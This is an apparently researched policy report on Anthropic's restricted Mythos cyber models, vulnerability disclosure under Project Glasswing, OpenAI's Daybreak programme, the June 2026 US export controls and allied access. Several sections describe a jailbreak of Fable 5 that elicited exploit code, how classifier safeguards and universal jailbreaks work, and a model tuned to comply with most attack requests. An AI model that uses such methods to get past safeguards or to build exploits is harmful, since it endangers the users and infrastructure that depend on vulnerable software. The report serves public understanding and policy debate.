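The most useful outside assessment is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), because it treats the two skills separately. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had thought the two models were equal, which Epoch attributes partly to tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly to older benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

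Epoch could not tell how much of the improvement in finding flaws came from the model. Twenty-one large organisations published 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Glasswing had also spent heavily on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than searching a whole program for one. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, networking software that had already been checked very heavily, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Epoch concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was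 better at identifying which flaws were serious.

If that is right, organisations outside Glasswing lost less than the announcement implied. Carlini and colleagues urged them to start with public models, which they expected to find many hundreds of flaws for companies that had never tried this. Outsiders could not get the restricted model's skill at proving which flaws an attacker could exploit. Criminals would want that skill most, which is a good reason to restrict it.

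### One flaw, from the model to the public

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a free software library that billions of devices use to make secure connections. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the digital certificates that devices check to confirm a website is genuine, and so pass off a fake bank site as real. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's public record of the finding, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*.

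| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned what |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Anthropic logs the flaw and reports it to wolfSSL, which acknowledges it the same day | Anthropic's researchers, then wolfSSL's maintainers |
| 8 April | wolfSSL releases a repaired version | Anyone who reads the release notes learns that a critical flaw existed and how to remove it |
| 22 May | Anthropic describes the forged-certificate attack | The public learns that Mythos Preview had built a working exploit |
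| 2 June | Anthropic publishes its report | Anyone can read the technical cause |

For thirteen days, Anthropic and, at least in outline, the maintainers of the wolfSSL library knew a working method of impersonating websites. The release notes, reproduced in a post on Openwall (2026), credit Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic with reporting the flaw. Publishing them helped attackers as well as users, because a repair shows where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could build exploits from little more than a flaw's public reference number and the code change that fixed it. A router that uses the old version of wolfSSL stays exposed until its manufacturer ships the new one and somebody installs it.

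No Glasswing partner appears in that sequence, and other findings were handled differently. Anthropic passed a second wolfSSL flaw to Calif, an outside security firm, which checked it and told the maintainers a week after its discovery. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* dates the repair to 7 May but also places it in the version released on 8 April, so the dates in these records are not all exact. Anthropic also found a flaw in Firecracker, a program Amazon wrote to keep cloud customers' work separate. Firecracker's maintainer was a Glasswing launch partner, and AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) announced the repair on the day Glasswing began.

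Partners that search their own code see the results before the public does, and at first their contracts stopped them from warning anyone outside the programme. Anthropic said the partners had asked for this because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. It changed the terms in May amid pressure from lawmakers, including a letter in which Representative Josh Gottheimer argued that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" (Quartz, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, partners are now allowed but not required to tell other companies' security teams, regulators, software maintainers, the press and the public, provided they allow time for repairs and withhold details that would help an attacker.

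Anthropic still knows of far more suspected flaws than it has reported. Its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026), counted 37,966 that Mythos Preview and other Claude models had found in open-source software by 2 November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic and the firms had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, most of them without an outside check, and maintainers had repaired 629 flaws. That leaves roughly 28,000 suspected flaws that no outside firm had reviewed and no maintainer had heard about. Many may be false or trivial, but a thief who copied the list could use it to find flaws to attack.

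Outsiders can check only a little of this. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details that would change if any word in them changed. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can confirm that they match the hash. Until then, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the public sees dates and later a severity rating, but not which program has the flaw. Outsiders can't yet check the hash for the wolfSSL certificate flaw because Anthropic has withheld the full text behind it, which mentions other findings that are still secret.

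The security company VulnCheck complained in June that ten findings were still unpublished after Anthropic's own 90-day deadline. Anthropic has since shortened the deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for the two most serious grades and 45 days for the rest, but Anthropic can grant most of the exceptions itself.

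### Arguments over the company's discretion

Anthropic could act quickly because it needed nobody's permission. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public heard of it. An article in Just Security points out that no regulator had the authority to require the restriction and no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model. Waiting for a public process would have meant withholding the model from defenders too, or releasing it without rules.

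Anthropic also knew the model better than anyone else, but outsiders had to take much of that knowledge on trust. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, and David Lie made this complaint in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security. They compared the announcement to a highlight reel. Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but had not disclosed how often the model raised false alarms.

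Anthropic partly answered them in its progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were both real and as serious as the model had rated them. That is worse than the April figure, though the two measure slightly different things. Anthropic sends the most severe findings for review first, so these rates may not hold for the thousands still awaiting review.

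Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview mainly to give defenders time. In June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The lead over its closest competitor was probably shorter, since Epoch's central estimates put Mythos Preview only about four months ahead of GPT-5.5. Whether defenders could use that time depended on their staff. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, but open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers, fell behind. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports, and by November they had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them, as far as Anthropic could tell.

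The objection that Anthropic had no public mandate is harder to answer. Schneier and Lie accept that the company was trying to act responsibly, but they object that it decided alone which infrastructure to defend first, while the people who would suffer from a mistake "never had a say". Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that it made no sense that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". He also asked about the companies and countries that did not get access.

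Releasing the model to everyone, or to no one, would also have been a private decision. Letting the US government choose who got access would have given Americans some say, but it would not have helped the countries Bengio had in mind, several of which soon asked for access themselves. The government might also have favoured its own uses. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, nonetheless urges policymakers to treat such capabilities as a national security risk that needs urgent action. These objections don't justify leaving the choice with Anthropic permanently, and the company itself suggested that an independent body bringing together public and private organisations might eventually run such projects. Schneier and Lie expect regulation to take a long time. In the meantime, they want independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures,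 and paid access for academic and civil-society researchers. Anthropic could have met most of those demands in April without giving the model to any more companies.

Anthropic's commercial interests are another reason for suspicion. At least four of the eleven launch partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom) supply or finance its computing. Any security company left off the list had to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which were on it. The launch also drew enormous attention while Anthropic was weighing investment offers that valued it at more than $900 billion, and The Next Web quotes Schneier calling the launch "very much a PR play". Even so, any sensible selection would have included the makers of the main operating systems, browsers and clouds, and Anthropic gave up revenue by not selling the model widely. Favouritism would be easier to hide among the 40 or more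 organisations it did not name. Publishing their names with a reason for each would have dealt with much of the suspicion, but it would also have shown attackers where to look, as some partners feared.

A small hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, provided the hospital installs the update. Quartz reports that banks in the programme also passed findings to community and regional banks outside it. Schneier and Lie are more worried about software that no large vendor maintains, such as the programs inside medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. They suspect the model does worse on such software because little in the model's training data resembles it, but that an attacker who knows the field could guide the model to success. They propose giving specialists in those fields controlled access to the model.

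The June expansion into water, power and healthcare partly addressed this, although a standard of 100 million people affected still favours big vendors. Wider access also creates more accounts to steal. That risk seems worth taking for specialist software, because the original partners had neither the knowledge nor much reason to check it.

### Whether scarce compute explains the restriction

At the end of April the White House opposed expanding Glasswing from about 50 organisations to 120, an anonymous official told the *Wall Street Journal*. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, the White House feared misuse and believed Anthropic had too little computing power to serve more users without slowing the model for federal agencies, including the National Security Agency. If the White House was right about the computing power, both caution and a lack of chips were limiting access.

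By a rough estimate, 70 more partners would probably not have strained Anthropic much. The $100 million in credits comes to about $2 million for each of the first 50 organisations, so 70 more at the same rate would use about $140 million of the model's time at list price. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025, estimated from OpenAI's, was roughly $6.8 billion. The added use would be about 2% of that, or 8% of an average quarter's bill if the partners used all their credits within three months. The share could be higher if partners went far beyond their credits, or lower because Anthropic was growing quickly by April.

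Anthropic probably could not have served Mythos to all its customers in April even if it had wanted to. The company was already rationing Claude that spring. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi interprets the model's abilities as roughly what one would expect once developers could again increase model size, and a larger model needs more computing power for every answer. The Next Web, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic was raising money partly to pay for the infrastructure to offer Mythos more widely.

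A shortage of chips alone does not explain what Anthropic did, though. If that had been the only problem, it could have raised the price until demand fell. Instead, it gave free use of the model to organisations it had chosen for the importance of their software. On 22 May, more than two weeks after announcing the lease of Colossus 1, Anthropic still said it was not releasing such a model to the public because safeguards against misuse were not strong enough.

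The June expansion is harder to interpret because more chips and fewer political objections could each have made it possible. It added twice as many organisations as the White House had opposed adding in April. It came four weeks after the lease, and after what Anthropic described as several weeks of close work with the government and others. Compute may well have affected how fast Glasswing grew, but there is no sign that it determined who got access, or that the companies renting chips to Anthropic tried to use them to control access.

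### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

From the start, OpenAI gave many more people access to its security models than Anthropic did. In April it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which The Next Web describes as weaker than Mythos at finding flaws, to thousands of vetted defenders. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a successor on 7 May. The company then grouped its security offerings as Daybreak, which CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* calls more open than Anthropic's programme, though access is still carefully controlled.

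Since August, Daybreak has had two levels. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. Blue gives them OpenAI's general-purpose models without the outer filters that block many security questions on the ordinary service. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find unknown flaws, build exploits and refuse fewer risky requests.

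The two levels differ greatly in how often the models comply with requests. On OpenAI's own set of requests about advanced attack techniques, GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model, complied with 1.5% under the usual safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%. Yet on a benchmark where models turn known browser flaws into exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber in the standard setting. An approved user who words a request acceptably may therefore get more help from Blue than the 2.0% compliance rate suggests.

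Both individuals and organisations can apply to Daybreak. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the intended use, the risks, and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. Users must attest that their work is authorised, and OpenAI monitors what they do. Since 1 September, individual accounts have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that prevents someone from logging in with a stolen password alone.

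These rules are much better than Glasswing's for a researcher who works alone on insulin pumps, because OpenAI asks who the applicant is, whereas Anthropic asked how many people depended on the applicant's software. But OpenAI has to judge and monitor thousands of users, any of whom might lie about their purpose or lose control of an account. Some people who thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger of Mythos have noted that GPT-5.5's release brought no cyber catastrophe, according to Epoch AI, but that is weak evidence about a model several months further ahead.

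Like Anthropic, OpenAI learns about vulnerabilities early. By August, its staff had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, each of which could give an attacker extra privileges. OpenAI did not name the system because repairs were still under way.

Anthropic has moved towards OpenAI's approach. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, far more than it could select one by one. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use its best models with fewer of the filters that block risky requests. The programme now has three levels, and Glasswing's members are moving into one called Specialized Access. Security teams apply for the level that fits their work, and Anthropic decides whether they qualify.

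## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models and the response of allied governments

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US government decided who could use Anthropic's two newest models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The letter arrived three days before a G7 summit, where European leaders asked the US government for access.

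### Launch, shutdown and return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's account of the text. The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. In export law that term covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and organisations incorporated elsewhere, so it included some of Anthropic's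 own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and gave no reason. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models that night and kept its older ones running.

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later he lifted the controls on both models.

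| Date in 2026 | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public, worldwide | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | First Commerce letter | None | None |
| 26 June | Second Commerce letter | None | US organisations on the government's list |
| 30 June to 1 July | Commerce lifts the controls | The public, worldwide | The same US organisations, with more to follow |

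The more dangerous model came back first, probably because its users were few enough to list by name.

By then Anthropic had changed its safeguards and promised to give officials early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, tell them quickly about serious safeguard failures, and set aside computing power for government testing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* credits these commitments with persuading Commerce to drop the licence requirement. Anthropic also said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, would get Mythos 5. The government therefore kept some influence over the access list after its legal order ended.

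### What Amazon's researchers found

Officials gave their reasons anonymously. One told Axios on 12 June that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" the model, meaning it had found a way around the model's safeguards. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the official also said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official said the model would have to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks.

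The other company was Amazon, which is Anthropic's supplier, investor and rival. Its researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Officials had passed on the evidence only verbally.

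How serious this was depends on how Fable's safeguards work. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, check each exchange and block the model's answer when a request looks harmful. Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a prompt that gets past them will usually unlock only something harmless. A more serious jailbreak unlocks one dangerous task, and the most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

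Anthropic placed Amazon's finding in the mildest group. When it repeated the test, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, attackers gained nothing by using this technique on Fable 5. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more ordinary programming work.

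These were Anthropic's own tests, and it had a great deal of revenue at stake. But it also reported that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This seems at odds with the department's defence of its order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When asked who had carried it out, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

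A better argument for the order concerns the safeguards as a whole, not just this one technique. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, so only the safeguards kept the general public from the hacking skills that Anthropic was reserving for chosen defenders. Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official who agreed, and who knew that federal systems still had unrepaired flaws, had reason to want a few more weeks. But this reasoning supports delaying the release for everyone, as the administration had requested, and has little to do with nationality.

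Amazon's role is also relevant to what chip owners can do. Its researchers tested a publicly sold product, so they did not need to see inside a data centre, and the warning then reached the government. Amazon did not threaten Anthropic's computing supply. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but told the committee, "It wasn't based on a phone call."

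### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence to export something other companies may still export freely. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers he cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that goods or technology will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

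Lawyers thought the order fit the regulation poorly. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the order applied worldwide, covering Canadian accountants as well as Chinese intelligence officers. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

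It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the regulations, a company makes a "deemed export" when it releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, and never sees the weights or the code. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

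The department's best reply would be that access to a model reveals some of its technology through distillation, in which a rival sends the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. *Harvard Law Review* counters that engineers can, with effort, reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude that version. The order was easier to justify for Anthropic's foreign engineers, since those who work directly with the weights do handle the technology itself.

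On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler replied in July that export-control letters of this kind did not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Legion LegalTech, a company whose Canadian staff had lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

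Anthropic itself obeyed the order and negotiated instead of going to court, though it said that it disagreed. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may find this approach quicker than litigation. The order's doubtful legal basis gave Anthropic little protection in practice, because it had to comply within hours and a lawsuit takes months.

### Why a rule about foreigners removed the models for everyone

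Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality when they used its models, because an email address and a payment card do not reveal citizenship. Blocking foreign internet connections would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners living in the United States.

Much of the traffic comes from software rather than a person typing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes companies that build a model into internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents. When a customer's software sends a request, Anthropic cannot tell whether an American or an Indian employee triggered it. Mythos 5 had few customers, but large technology companies employ people of many nationalities. Lutnick's second letter solved that problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign staff. According to HSF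 Kramer, Anthropic later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect citizenship data.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans too, and that it chose export controls knowing Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model. The earlier request for a pause and the official's remark about locking the model down support this reading. If it is correct, the government created a licensing system for frontier models without a law authorising it, ten days after Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review and disclaimed any licensing.

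The order worked because a single company could carry it out. Anthropic is American, so its managers faced American penalties if they disobeyed. It had never released its models' weights, and if it had, Lutnick's letter would have had no effect. The cloud companies that also sell its models are American, and its known large clusters are in Indiana and Memphis.

The government sent its order to Anthropic, which held the model weights, and did not need to interfere with the chips or contact their owners. The clusters kept serving Claude Opus 4.8. The order was faster and more precise than using SpaceX's right to take back the Colossus machines would have been.

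### Security measure or punishment

Anthropic was already in court with another part of the government. It had tried to stop the military from using Claude for fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action, according to Fortune (2026).

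In late August, Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful. She called the government's evidence "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her finding that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for retaliating against critics. She noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which it would hardly have done if it feared sabotage. A narrower case about a different Pentagon rule was still before an appeals court in Washington.

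That history makes it reasonable to suspect the Commerce letter as well. The National (2026) reported that Trump called Anthropic "radical left" and "woke" in a social media post. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although according to Anthropic it could do everything described in Amazon's report. *Transformer* concluded that outsiders could hardly tell a safety motive from an attempt to crush a disliked company.

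But Lin was judging a different act by a different department, and several facts about June fit a security motive better. Officials had a specific report from a company that would lose money if Anthropic suffered. Before issuing the order, they asked Anthropic to pause, and they withdrew the order once Anthropic had blocked the technique. In the same month, the government asked OpenAI, which was on good terms with the Pentagon, to restrict its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at first, and OpenAI agreed. Anthropic had refused to pause, which may explain its harsher treatment as well as politics does.

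The most likely explanation is that officials were genuinely alarmed by a finding they had not had time to assess, and that months of hostility had made them unwilling to take Anthropic's word that it meant little. A published standard for when a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model would have helped both sides. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover.

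### British and European access

Britain was better placed than any other ally. Its AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing in April, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was also one of "only a handful" of organisations that had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release.

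This gave the British government early knowledge, which it used to advise companies and regulators, but no power over the models. British users lost access to them on 12 June like everyone else, and the minister could say only that the government was in touch with Washington. In the same debate, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member claimed that the institute had found ways around the safeguards before launch, including one that might produce instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The member wanted the institute to have legal power to delay a launch. The minister confirmed the testing but did not address the claim, and preferred to rely on existing regulators.

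Early access also depends on the developer continuing to grant it. In September Anthropic released an updated model, Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to the institute, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It was the first time the institute had missed a major model before launch, and Anthropic did not explain why. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

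The European Union had to negotiate for months. In May, thirty members of the European Parliament called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access to Mythos. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a hearing because of the short notice. OpenAI meanwhile offered the Commission one of its own models. IAPP quotes OpenAI's negotiator George Osborne, a former British finance minister, on helping to defend Europe's institutions and utilities.

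In early June, Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. The two sides were still working out how to make the access secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. One question was how much access Anthropic could gain to EU systems when European bodies used the model, as heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported. The EU lost this offer days later, though Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes it as having lost access.

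The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5. The export controls account for eighteen days of the roughly fourteen weeks since the offer, so most of the delay had other causes. On 2 August, the Commission had gained enforceable powers under the EU's AI Act over general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and it had said it would seek access if necessary. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission did not say whether this pressure produced the agreement. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. It did not get Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, and neither Anthropic nor the Commission disclosed which safeguards were active in the version ENISA was testing.

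### The G7 meeting in Evian

G7 leaders met in the French resort of Evian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June, while both models were offline. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries talked to Lutnick about a scheme that would let "trusted partners" abroad use advanced American models. Diplomats told Reuters that the partners might be countries or companies, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

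European leaders made their case publicly at a working lunch on the last day, attended by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that safe access was in both sides' interest because Europe and America already depended on each other's technology and financial systems. She also praised the American effort to make developers act responsibly, Reuters reported, and compared testing models to testing aircraft. French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist", and warned that American AI companies might lose value if they could switch off access like a light, according to Newsday (2026).

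The G7's official text, *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), was much more cautious. The leaders asked their group of cybersecurity experts to share more information, given recent developments in frontier models, but mentioned neither Anthropic nor access. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (Macron, 2026), the French president went further and announced an agreement to work on a platform through which democracies would set common standards and share what they learned about security risks. Ministers were to complete the work in September.

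Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, reported that Macron also expected progress on wider access within weeks. Fable 5 returned two weeks later. There is no sign that the summit caused this, since the model's return depended on technical changes and promises to the US government, and the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American.

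### The case for national AI systems

Cameron Kerry, who was acting Commerce Secretary in 2013, thinks the order damaged the administration's strategy of getting the world to adopt American AI. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) compares the order with Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. After the leaks, President Obama assured Americans that the programme did not apply to them, which implied that it did apply to everyone else. European customers looked for other suppliers, and the distrust outlasted Obama's reforms. Kerry expects a similar reaction to an order that treated allies as adversaries. He quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technological sovereignty, calling the cutoff "another wake-up call … for Europe".

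The order gave advocates of national AI a vivid example, but the evidence that it changed government spending is weaker. Kerry counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 national AI projects, too many to have started in three weeks. The £1.6 billion for AI companies and hardware that the British minister cited on 16 June was part of existing plans, and the Commission had presented its package of measures before the cutoff. Macron's promise at Evian of more money for French AI is the clearest commitment tied to the dispute.

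Money might not make Britain independent anyway. In the Lords debate Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, proposed that the institute lead the training of a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". Such a model could help public services but would be unlikely to match Mythos at finding software flaws. The chips needed to train Grok 4 in a month would alone have cost at least $3.4 billion at the H100's launch price, more than the whole British programme. Renting the chips would be far cheaper but would probably mean depending on an American owner again. The minister instead defined sovereignty as making some part of the technology that other countries cannot do without. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such guarantees would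 address the weakness the order exposed, because no contract with Anthropic could have kept the models running on 12 June.

In its public reply to allies, the administration discussed security but hardly mentioned their dependence. During the summit, a White House official said that Trump's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and would keep working on the security concerns about Anthropic's model. The administration had offered more in February, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told a summit in India that the United States would help other countries achieve strategic autonomy in AI. A government considering that offer now also has to consider what Kessler told Congress in July, that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

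## Executive Order 14409, GPT-5.6 and government review before release

Ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which offered officials a gentler way to examine a frontier model. Developers could volunteer to let the government test a model before anyone else outside the company used it, and officials could help choose the first outside users. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in much this way, to about 20 companies, at the White House's request. People have argued ever since about whether a developer can really refuse.

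### The text of the order

The White House had planned to sign a nearly identical order in late May but abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The Information reported that under a version officials described to companies that month, developers would have shared their models up to 90 days before release. The version Trump signed allows up to 30 days. Industry representatives argued that a longer wait would delay their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

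Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the review process. Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up classified benchmarks that test a model's skill at attacking and defending computer systems. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting several other officials. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The government shares the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

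Unlike President Biden's 2023 order, Trump's order sets no training-compute threshold. Testing for hacking skill measures the danger more directly, but testers have to use the model, which requires the developer's cooperation. Owning the chips therefore gives a company no part in deciding which models the government reviews.

The same departments had to design a voluntary framework with the industry. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to select those partners. Trump set no limit on how long the partners may have the model before its public release, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

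Trump also included a clause under which nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This clause only stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, although a White House official later cited it as a bar on licensing. Section 5 leaves each department the powers it has under other laws, so Lutnick did not breach the order when he used export law against Anthropic. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to sue over how the government carries out the order. Most executive orders include this provision, but it matters more here because there is no published federal rule on releasing models that a developer could invoke instead.

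The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, warns that the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or testers run out of time. It also warns that sensitive details about models and cyber threats would accumulate in federal systems, which would attract attackers.

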